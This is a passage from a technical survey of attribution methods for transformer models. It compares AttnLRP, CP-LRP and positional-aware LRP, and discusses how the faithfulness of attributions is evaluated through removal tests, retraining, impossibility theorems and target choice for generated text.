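CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, and about equally well on IMDB. In the removal tests, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB. Leave-one-out does worse than both in these tests, and on IMDB its gap is less than half of theirs, perhaps partly because it measures each token's effect with all the others present, while the perturbation curves remove many tokens together. On IMDB, You and colleagues also removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save time. Close agreement with leave-one-out therefore does not guarantee a good perturbation curve, and whether leave-one-out should be the reference is a separate question.

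AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 on SST is too small to mean much. When You and colleagues used CP-LRP's treatment in every layer except the first, the gap was 0.98, and it fell to 0.79 when they used it in the first layer too. Changing one layer out of twelve moved the score by almost five times AttnLRP's lead.

### What the softmax rule may get wrong

You and your colleagues suspect two errors in how AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax. One is that softmax produces equal weights when all the raw attention scores are equal, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens that supplied no evidence. This doesn't quite fit AttnLRP's formula, which gives each raw score a relevance of 0 if all the scores are 0, and relevances that add up to 0 if the scores share some other value. However, the equal split between attention weights and values has by then already sent half of the relevance to the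 weights, so the values receive only the other half, even though they account for the entire result in these cases.

The other suspected error comes from the straight-line approximation. Suppose two tokens both have a raw score of 5, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The slope of a token's weight with respect to its own score is 0.25, so the approximation predicts that setting the score to zero would lower the weight by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The weight falls by only 0.49, and it could never fall by more than 0.5. With scores of 10 and 0, the approximation instead underestimates the drop in the larger weight, predicting about 0.0005 when the real drop is 0.5.

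To find out which layers matter, You and colleagues switched from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's in some layers only. The figures are correlations with leave-one-out:

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

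They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers, several of which have fairly flat attention. The SST results support this well, since changing only the last six layers works slightly better than changing all twelve. On IMDB the differences are small, and changing only the last two layers makes the agreement worse.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split. CP-LRP both gives the values all the relevance instead of half and stops any from reaching the softmax, so the rise from 0.22 to 0.52 could come from either change. Apart from the small digit networks, all the evidence is from the 12-layer BERT-base. You et al. acknowledge that masking tokens may give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, but don't offer a corrected rule.

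Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *HiLRP*, based on vision transformers. They found that 0.29 of the target score remained after propagation with AttnLRP's softmax rule, compared with 0.82 with constant attention weights. On ViT-B, the softmax rule located the object better but more than doubled the conservation error. They therefore regard its map as a contrast-enhanced picture, not a decomposition of the logit. Achtibat and colleagues would reply that the missing relevance belongs to the softmax's bias term and is not lost, but the pixel map still leaves most of the logit unexplained.

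### The case for crediting queries and keys

CP-LRP is still not the safer choice in general. Its rule always assigns zero relevance to queries and keys, so the zero is not evidence that they had no effect, as in the earlier example of the red car and the blue bike.

Achtibat and colleagues show how this can change a heatmap. On the Everest prompt mentioned earlier, which asks how high the climbers got, they explained the first digit after "8,". AttnLRP gave the highest relevance to the correct token in the article. CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the marker that opens the text, a frequent attention sink, and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "Context" and "attracts". This is one example, but it is consistent with the perturbation tests on LLaMa 2, where AttnLRP clearly outperformed CP-LRP. CP-LRP also cannot identify which neurons in the query and key layers matter.

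Holding attention constant is still common. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a newer method, DAVE, that does so, and describes such rules as conditioned on the forward pass. A CP-LRP map can fairly be read the same way, as showing which tokens supplied the content, given where the model attended.

### Adding a constant to every raw score

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If we add the same number $t$ to all of them, every exponential grows by the factor $e^t$, which cancels in the division, and the attention weights stay the same. The relevance that AttnLRP gives to each raw score does change. The rule is

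$$R(a_i) = a_i \, g_i, \qquad g_i = R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)$$

where $a_i$ is a raw score and $s_i$ the resulting weight. Adding $t$ leaves $g_i$ alone but turns the relevance into $(a_i + t) \, g_i$. The $g_i$ add up to zero because the weights add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same while its division among the scores changes.

The earlier example had raw scores of ln 3 and 0, weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 on those weights. Here $g$ is 0.75 for one token and −0.75 for the other:

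| Constant added | Raw scores | Relevance of first score | Relevance of second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 and 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2.10 and 1 | 1.57 | −0.75 | 0.82 |
| −ln 3 | 0 and −1.10 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 11.10 and 10 | 8.32 | −7.50 | 0.82 |

All four rows have the same attention weights and output, but the credit can go entirely to the first score, entirely to the second, or to both in large amounts of opposite sign.

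Whether this affects the relevance of the input tokens depends on where the constant comes from. BERT adds a learned bias vector to every key. The dot product of this bias with a given query is the same for all keys, so it shifts all of the query's raw scores equally and does not change the attention weights. Two copies of BERT that differ only in their key biases therefore compute the same function, but AttnLRP gives their raw scores different relevances. The relevances of the input tokens are unaffected, because one step further back the epsilon rule assigns each key's extra relevance to the bias, and the extra amounts for the query cancel.

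If the constant comes from a component that all the token vectors share, no bias absorbs it, so it affects the tokens. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) constructs a pair of networks of this kind. One receives the original inputs, and the other receives the same inputs plus a fixed vector, which its first-layer bias cancels. The networks have the same predictions and gradients, but Gradient×Input, and any LRP rule equivalent to it, multiplies those gradients by different input values and so gives different scores.

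The softmax that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities has the same weakness. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an experiment that added the same amount to every logit of an image classifier. The amount was calculated from the activations in one corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied by 10. This changed the attributions of the logits but not the class probabilities. A simple remedy at the output is to explain the difference between two logits, as Arras and colleagues did with singular and plural verbs, because an amount added equally to both cancels.

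*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT, includes an older correction. For each neuron that feeds the final softmax, DeepLIFT subtracts the neuron's average weight over all classes, so a neuron that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero. One could try something similar inside attention by subtracting the mean from the raw scores before applying AttnLRP's rule. In the example, each score would then get 0.41 whatever constant had been added. But the second raw score in the first row of the table is 0, so giving it a relevance of 0.41 would mean dividing by zero one step further back. AttnLRP's rule was designed to avoid this instability.

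### Position as part of the input

The rules described so far assign all the relevance that reaches the input to the tokens. But a transformer also receives each token's position, which is the only difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating each input as a token paired with its position. Its method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), otherwise uses AttnLRP's rules.

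The simplest case is an encoding that the model adds to the token's embedding, $x_i = e_i + p_i$. The epsilon rule for sums then gives the position its share, separately for each number in the vector:

$$R(p_i) = \frac{p_i}{e_i + p_i + \varepsilon} \, R(x_i)$$

The rule splits relevance between the embedding and the position in proportion to their contributions. If the embedding contributes 3, the position contributes 1 and the relevance is 2, the embedding gets 1.5 and the position gets 0.5. The same rule applies whether the model learned the position vectors or uses fixed sine and cosine waves. A map of the embeddings alone leaves out the positions' share, which was between 9% and 22% of the total relevance in three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer.

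For the rotary encodings of LLaMA models, PA-LRP treats the rotation matrix $\Theta_i$ as one more factor in a product and gives it half of the relevance of the rotated queries and keys:

$$R(\Theta_i) = \frac{1}{2} R(\Theta_i q_i) + \frac{1}{2} R(\Theta_i k_i)$$

The equal split is again a convention. A rotation angle of zero leaves a token's query and key unchanged, but the rotation still receives half of the relevance. The Shapley derivation of this split uses zero as the baseline, but leaving the query and key unrotated would be a more natural way to represent "no position".

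A third kind of encoding, ALiBi, adds to each raw score a term that depends only on the distance between two tokens. Bakish and colleagues use the epsilon rule for sums to pass this term's relevance back to the two position numbers. For tokens at positions 10 and 8, position 10 gets 5 times the relevance and position 8 gets −4 times (their printed formula lacks the minus sign). For positions 100 and 98, the factors are 50 and −49, even though the distance and therefore ALiBi's effect are the same, which is another form of the problem with the added constant.

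Bakish and colleagues argue that existing rules miss something important. They construct a two-token model in which the queries, keys and value weights are all zero, so only position and a constant bias remain. Standard LRP gives both tokens a relevance of zero, which they call unfaithful. Their calculation leaves out the softmax. With it, the attention weights would add up to 1 and the output would equal the bias at any position, so zero would be the right answer.

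The experiments are more persuasive, at least at first. Bakish and colleagues ran two perturbation tests, generation and pruning, and measured the area under the curve of squared errors, where lower is better. They also tried a map built from positional relevance alone.

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews, generation | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
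| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews, pruning | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews, generation | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews, pruning | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice, generation | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| Llama 3-8B, next token, generation | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

PA-LRP improves on AttnLRP in every row except pruning on Tiny-LLaMa. The paper reports a 51% reduction in error for Tiny-LLaMa in the generation test, but that figure is for the position-only map, and PA-LRP reduces the error by 39%.

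The position-only map does about as well as AttnLRP on LLaMa 2 and beats it in several other rows. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries a large part of the signal. But in the formula for rotary encodings, a token's positional relevance is half the relevance of its rotated query and key, which depends on the token's content as much as its position. The map may therefore show which tokens have important queries and keys. That would support sending relevance through the softmax, but not specifically crediting position.

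In its final step, PA-LRP scores each token by adding up only the positive parts of its relevance, across all the numbers in its embedding and the positional relevance from every layer. A token with parts of 3 and −2 therefore scores 3 instead of 1. The scores no longer add up to the target score, and the map leaves out evidence against the prediction, as in Chefer's method.

This step, together with the separate collection of positional relevance in each layer, seems to matter a lot. Without it, PA-LRP's generation error on LLaMa 2-7B rose from 6.52 to 7.12, still better than AttnLRP, and its pruning error rose from 6.33 to 7.16, worse than AttnLRP. PA-LRP also fell below AttnLRP in both tests on the other measure, the area under the activation curve. Testing a version of AttnLRP that also kept only positive parts would show how much of the improvement comes from position.

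On images, PA-LRP did better than AttnLRP whenever Bakish and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, raising the score from 43.8 to 50.1 for the smallest DeiT model. When they removed the most relevant patches first, where a lower score is better, PA-LRP was worse in three of six comparisons. For the largest model and the correct class, it scored 9.2 against AttnLRP's 8.0. In the heatmaps, positional relevance covers the whole of a snake or a shark, while AttnLRP picks out a few patches. This may explain the results, because a map that covers the whole object separates it well from the background but is less good at singling out the patches on which the prediction depends most.

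## How can one tell whether an attribution is faithful?

On images, the two removal orders led to different conclusions about PA-LRP, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness. No dataset can resolve the disagreement, because nobody knows how much each word or patch actually contributed to a logit. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox, since judging an explanation requires the same knowledge of the model's behavior that we want the explanation to provide.

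Even complete knowledge of the model would not be enough to tell whether an attribution is faithful, because two methods can score the same known function differently. For example, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input to its baseline of zero leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out scores both inputs 0. Shapley values instead average each input's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the inputs. The first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input scores one half.

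The leave-one-out scores correctly show that removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, but they don't show that the output needs at least one of them. The Shapley scores add up to the output, but they are also one half each for the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where removing either input brings the output to zero. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two inputs that back each other up from two that are both necessary, while leave-one-out can (it gives 0 and 0 in the first case, 1 and 1 in the second). This kind of redundancy, which Edin and colleagues illustrated with a firing squad, is common in transformers.

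*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can mislead about which features matter, in logical functions with arbitrarily many variables. It therefore argues against treating them as the truth that faster methods approximate, as some researchers do. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that exact values are infeasible to compute for large images and networks, and that the choice of reference value remains open.

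*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as masking words, rather than a single true answer. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within some tolerance (agreement) and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way (validity). Gradients tend to fail on agreement because a local slope doesn't predict the effect of a large change, while removal methods tend to fail on validity.

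### Removing features

Perturbation curves test agreement but usually neglect validity. Blanking half of a photograph gives the model an input unlike any in its training data. If the target score then collapses, the cause may be the missing patches or the unfamiliar input itself. BERT was at least pretrained with mask tokens. For their ABPC scores, Achtibat and colleagues removed words by setting their embeddings to zero, which LLaMa 2 was not trained on.

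*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the ranking of attribution methods depends on the baseline, the content that replaces removed pixels. It ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs by deletion, the most-relevant-first curve, with baselines including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. On ResNet50, an older image classifier, the ranking changed greatly with the baseline. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer (ViT).

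Even for a linear model, which attribution method does best on a deletion test depends on how the test removes inputs. Suppose $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5), so the inputs contribute 3 and 5. If removal sets an input to zero, removing the second lowers the output most, and Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients (IG) and leave-one-out all rank it first. If removal instead lowers an input by 0.5, the output drops by 1.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the plain gradient does best because it ranks the first input higher. Picard and colleagues give a general proof that the best deletion order depends on weights times inputs when inputs are set to zero, and only on the weights when noise is added. The order they name for noise should be reversed, because their noise is never negative and so raises the output wherever the weight is positive, but it still depends only on the weights.

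Picard and colleagues then looked for a baseline that removes information without producing strange images, and found that the usual baselines achieve one goal at the expense of the other. The classifier still made confident predictions on several supposedly empty images. Filling the removed region with a generative model keeps the image realistic but can restore the evidence. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator replaces the missing snow with more snow. Their own baseline is an image optimised so that the activations entering the classifier's last layer are zero. It balances the two goals better, but it has to be made separately for each model.

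The insertion test starts from the baseline image and adds the most relevant pixels first, so it is the least-relevant-first curve in reverse. Its rankings were steadier on ResNet50, but that was because about 80% of the score came from images far outside the training distribution. Blücher and colleagues had hoped that combining the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves, as ABPC does, would reduce the dependence on baselines. Picard and colleagues tested a wider range of baselines and found the combined rankings unstable too. A lead in ABPC, including AttnLRP's, therefore holds only for the baseline used to measure it.

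Some newer tests for language models remove each token to a degree that depends on its score, instead of cutting at a fixed rank. They therefore remove a different amount of text for a method that spreads its scores widely than for one that concentrates them on a few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise methods unfairly, and corrects for the expected loss of information.

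Removal tests can also give high scores to wrong attributions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that outscored leading methods on existing measures. In one photograph that Wu and colleagues examined, discussed below, a ViT's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 by the time 30% of the pixels had been removed, even in random order. After such a drop, the rest of the curve provides little information about the remaining 70%.

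### Size and sign

A perturbation curve uses only the order of the scores, so it would look the same whether an attribution gave two words scores of 3 and 2.9 or 300 and 0.1. Two later tests check more than this order.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) test whether attribution scores have the correct sign. They replace the feature with the largest absolute score and record whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the sign implies. It counts as a violation if a feature with a positive score was actually lowering the confidence. They average over three ways of removing a feature to limit the effect of any one baseline. The usual measures miss these errors, as explanations with many violations had nearly the same sufficiency scores as those with none.

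Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, check the size as well. They sort an image's pixels by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and replace one group at a time with the image's average colour. For every pair of groups, they ask whether the one with the higher total score caused at least as large a drop in confidence. The answer counts for more if the scores are far apart:

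$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij} \, (s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of group $i$, with the highest-scoring group first, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the pair is in the right order and −1 if not. Suppose three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly above the other two, which adds 2 and 4. The last pair is the wrong way round, which subtracts 2. The result is 4/8, or 0.5. Wu and colleagues call this measure SaCo. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random attribution should average 0.

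The table gives violation rates for two transformers that answer questions about images, and SaCo averages for three ViTs on ImageNet.

| Method | Violations (lower is better) | SaCo (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47% | about 0 |
| Gradient×Input | 50% | – |
| Raw attention | 45% | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 43% | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 42% | 0.16 |
| Chefer's method | 27% | 0.39 |
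| Gradient-weighted rollout | 21% | 0.46 |
| CP-LRP | – | 0.02 |

On LSTMs, convolutional networks and other models with a simple attention layer, IG had the wrong sign only 10% of the time and Gradient×Input 12%. On the transformers, both were close to chance, which fits the earlier account of how ordinary gradients behave in normalisation and attention. Neither study tested repaired gradients or AttnLRP.

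The two methods that do best in the violation test replace negative products with zero, so they never identify a feature as counting against the prediction. Since the test examines only the top feature, a method can pass by reliably finding one piece of supporting evidence. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method's negative scores are right.

Both tests also measure confidence, which is a probability, while many attributions explain a logit. Cai and colleagues show that the effects on the two can have opposite signs. A patch that adds 1 to the logit for "cat" and 2 to the logit for "dog" lowers the probability of "cat" if those are the only two classes. Giving the patch a positive attribution for the "cat" logit would be correct, but it would count as an error in the violation test.

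SaCo handles redundancy poorly because it removes groups one at a time. In the max example, each removal causes a drop of 0, and a tie counts as the right order, so any two unequal scores get a perfect 1. SaCo's results also depend on the number of groups. With five groups, gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.60 and ATTCAT, another combination of attention and gradients, scored 0.32. With twenty groups, they scored 0.37 and 0.36.

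*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the violation test failed to separate random maps from real attributions. The paper puts this down to out-of-distribution inputs, which are also a problem for perturbation curves.

Inside language models, too, attribution scores can track the size of an effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, then changed each feature's activation and measured the effect. With a linear probe, the scores from SHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) and IG had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction. The probe's own weights reached 0.41 for direction. One possible reason is that, in a linear model, SHAP and IG multiply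 each feature's weight by the feature's difference from its baseline. A feature below its baseline therefore gets a score with the opposite sign from its weight, even though increasing the feature still moves the output in the direction of the weight.

### Retraining on what is left

Another way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to train a model on them. In 2018 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new model on the altered images. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new model should do badly. For many popular methods, deleting the highest-scoring pixels hurt accuracy no more than deleting random ones.

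Cai and colleagues trace much of this to negative scores. The stroke that a 7 shares with a 1 may count against "7", so it gets a negative score and is not removed. The retrained model can then learn that the leftover stroke means "7". On handwritten digits, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels with the highest IG scores was still 97.0% accurate, compared with 78.6% after random removal.

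Their revision instead keeps the highest-scoring pixels and measures how well a model does with them alone. On the digits, a model given the pixels IG scored highest reached 99.0%. To save time, they also tried fine-tuning the original model, or only its last layer, which took about a hundredth of the work. Another advantage of retraining only the last layer is that the rest of the model is still the one the attribution was meant to explain.

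They applied this lower-compute version to ImageNet with ResNet50 and with Swin-T, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. The table shows accuracy in per cent after they kept or removed half of the pixels. For removal, they ranked pixels by absolute score, so they also removed pixels with strongly negative scores.

| Method | ResNet50, kept | ResNet50, removed | Swin-T, kept | Swin-T, removed |
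|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 38.1 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| Gradient×Input | 43.4 | 24.2 | 50.3 | 46.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.1 | 20.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.9 | 18.5 | 42.0 | 24.1 |

A good method should score above random in the "kept" columns and below random in the "removed" columns. IG does both on ResNet50. On Swin-T, it is modestly better than random when keeping pixels and slightly worse than random when removing them. Adding noise to the points along IG's path raised the "kept" figure from 52.0 to 68.5.

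Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. One is a long flat stretch on the path from the baseline, which would also explain why IG does hardly better than Gradient×Input here. Mehri and colleagues showed that LayerNorm produces such a stretch, and ResNet50 has no LayerNorm. The other cause is cancellation, as in $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$. The output is 0 all along the straight path from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), so IG gives both inputs 0, although changing either one alone would change the output.

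The revised test is not neutral. Cai and colleagues judge the schemes partly by whether they rank IG above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the plain gradient, as theory predicts, so the chosen test can't then confirm that theory. It also fills in the missing pixels with the same baseline that IG uses. Keeping pixels leaks information too, because the positions of the kept pixels depend on how the original model processes the image and may by themselves trace out a digit. The failure on Swin-T is more convincing than IG's successes because it goes against what the researchers expected.

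### Randomised weights and planted mechanisms

If an attribution explains a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, step by step, and by training networks on random labels. As Picard and colleagues summarise, these tests exposed methods whose maps depended only on the input image. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the edges of an object.

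Attention rollout can produce similar maps for trained and untrained transformers, in which case the map would reveal little about what the trained model learned. Its bias towards the first token, described earlier, appears when attention is spread evenly, as it roughly is in many untrained models that generate text from left to right. A trained model with an attention sink at the first token can give much the same map.

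Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a method's faithfulness than failing it. A program that turned the weights into random-looking noise would pass easily, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed. The test can therefore identify a method that ignores the model, but it can't rank the others by faithfulness.

A more direct approach is to build a case in which the answer is known. Researchers can plant a word in the training data that reveals the label, then check whether the attribution method gives that word a high score. This assumes that the model relies on the planted word, but a trained model may also use other clues. *AttributionLab* removes much of this doubt by testing methods in an environment that the experimenters control. The clearest requirement there is that a feature with no effect in any combination should get a score of zero. How to divide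 credit among the features that do matter remains open even when the mechanism is fully known, as the max function showed.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using texts in which neither particular words nor positions should indicate the class. If a method still favours certain words or positions, the preference is suspect, though it may come from a quirk of the trained model rather than from the method. The paper therefore checks its findings with removal tests, but predicts that these will work poorly on a model that doesn't rely on any particular feature of the text.

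Comparing a heatmap with the outline of an object, or with a marked answer in a text, avoids all these constructions but measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A faithful heatmap that highlighted the snow behind the husky would score badly against an outline of the dog.

An explanation that scores well on faithfulness may still not be useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure were all poor predictors of how much attributions helped people in practice.

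### What a complete attribution can't tell

The tests so far check whether particular methods work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) instead proves a limit on all methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

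The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and wants to decide between two ways the model might behave near the input. For instance, does a loan applicant's score rise or fall with a slightly higher income? *Sensitivity* and *specificity* are the rates at which the decision is right when the first or the second behaviour holds, each taken for the least favourable model. For any decision rule,

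$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee anything better than a coin flip.

A positive score from a complete attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output. Suppose a function has a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1. A complete attribution must then give that feature a score of $f(1) - f(0)$. For $f(x) = x$, the score is 1 and the function is rising at the input. Now let $g(x)$ be $3x$ up to 0.5 and $2 - x$ after that. Its score is also 1, because it too goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but it is falling at the input. A score of zero also doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

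The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline extends outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

The theorem concerns the worst possible model, and training might produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost every case, at predicting whether a feature should go up or down and at finding features the model is sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the networks was a transformer, and the features in the image tests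 were single pixels, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to words or patches.

A second reply to the theorem is that complete attributions were not designed to predict the effect of small changes. IG divides up the difference in output between the input and a baseline, and in the example both functions did rise by 1. The result is a warning to people who read such scores as advice about small changes, a practice Bilodeau and colleagues found even in work on clinical trials. The plain gradient provably predicts the effect of small enough changes, but it is one of the weaker guides to what happens when a word is removed.

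IG satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what can be inferred from its scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. AttnLRP's scores sum to the target score only if the biases are counted, and they don't generally sum to the difference between the target score and its value at a baseline, so the theorem doesn't directly cover AttnLRP. This doesn't guarantee that AttnLRP's scores are faithful.

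Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. They calculate that, for ten features of a model whose output changes gradually, about 20,000 queries would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of the cases in which changing a feature by 5% moves the output by over 1%.

### Correlated features

Other results concern features that occur together. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Interventional Shapley values replace $x_1$ while leaving $x_2$ alone, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. Conditional Shapley values use the expected output given the known features. Since either feature reveals the output, each gets half the credit. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches define the same contributions only when the features are independent. Interventional values describe the model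 more closely but require testing it on combinations that never occur, while conditional values stay with realistic inputs but give credit to a feature the model ignores.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It presents this as more pessimistic than Bilodeau's result, which relies on functions with many bends. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the max function, a single score of 1 for the pair would describe the output correctly. Someone still has to find the groups, and a long text has a great many candidates.

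*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) across models trained on the same data. A proof checker has verified the theorem. If two features carry the same information, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes between runs, and a stable ranking is wrong about at least one model. The paper proposes averaging over models, which allows ties. Instability between training runs matters when people treat an attribution as a fact about the data or the task, but it is not a fault in an attribution meant to explain one fixed language model.

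### How often the measures disagree

*DocXEval* compared how nine faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods across its document models, datasets and settings. Five of the measures, including ABPC, agreed strongly with one another. A sixth correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, and a seventh was weakly related to just one of them. The remaining two, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none and were also poor at telling explanation methods apart.

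Strong agreement between measures is limited evidence that they are right, because measures that all remove features and record how the output changes will tend to make the same mistakes. When Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four common removal measures, its rank correlation with each was only 0.18 to 0.22, while the four measures' correlation with one another averaged 0.48. Even among those four, IG ranked highest on the three that remove the most relevant pixels first, but lowest on the one that removes the least relevant pixels first.

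Some measures hardly distinguish between attribution methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested ViTs and convolutional networks with faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of the removed pixels' attribution scores. Averages for all methods and models lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by 0.22 to 0.25 around their mean. A statistical test showed no evidence of a difference between the methods (p = 0.57). On a related measure, the faithfulness estimate, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on a ResNet and −0.09 on MaxViT-S, a vision transformer that also uses convolutions.

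How two methods compare can depend on the measure used. When Achtibat and colleagues tested ViT-B-16, CP-LRP without the gamma rule and gradient-weighted rollout had almost equal ABPC. In Wu and colleagues' tests on three ViTs, the same two methods scored 0.02 and 0.46 on SaCo, respectively. The studies differ in baseline, models and whether they track logits or probabilities, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap in SaCo scores.

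## What changes when the model writes a long answer?

A classifier gives each label its own logit, which is the obvious number for an attribution to explain. When a model writes an answer, it computes a new set of logits for each token, so someone has to define a score for the whole answer before an attribution can explain it.

### Choosing the target

Suppose a model answers the prompt "City with the Golden Gate:" with two tokens, "San" and "Francisco". To keep the arithmetic small, assume it has only two candidates at each step, "San" or "A" and then "Francisco" or "Diego". These are made-up logits for the full prompt and for the prompt with one part removed:

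| Prompt | "San" | "A" | "Francisco" | "Diego" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Without "City" | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Without "Golden Gate" | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Leave-one-out ranks the two parts differently depending on the target:

| Target score | "City" | "Golden Gate" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "San" | 2 | 1 |
| Logit of "Francisco" | 2 | 1 |
| "Francisco" minus "Diego" | 0 | 3 |
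| Log-probability of "San Francisco" | 0.26 | 0.72 |

"City" raises the logits of city names in general, so it comes first for either single logit, but it does nothing to help the model choose between the two cities. The last row uses the log-probability of the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, which adds up one term per token:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability of the entire response in this way. This method suits short answers, but if a response has 500 tokens of working and a two-token result, the sum mostly reflects the working.

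*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to explain one of three targets: a single logit, the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, the last two versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) changes the comparison instead of the target. It allows any token in the vocabulary to take a prompt token's place, rather than deleting the prompt token.

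### Carrying credit back through the model's own text

When a model writes "San Francisco", it generates "San" first and then uses it as input to generate "Francisco". An attribution for "Francisco" may therefore give "San" most of the credit. The backward pass stops at the embedding of "San" because picking a token from a list of probabilities is a discrete step without a gradient, so the attribution doesn't show what led the model to write "San".

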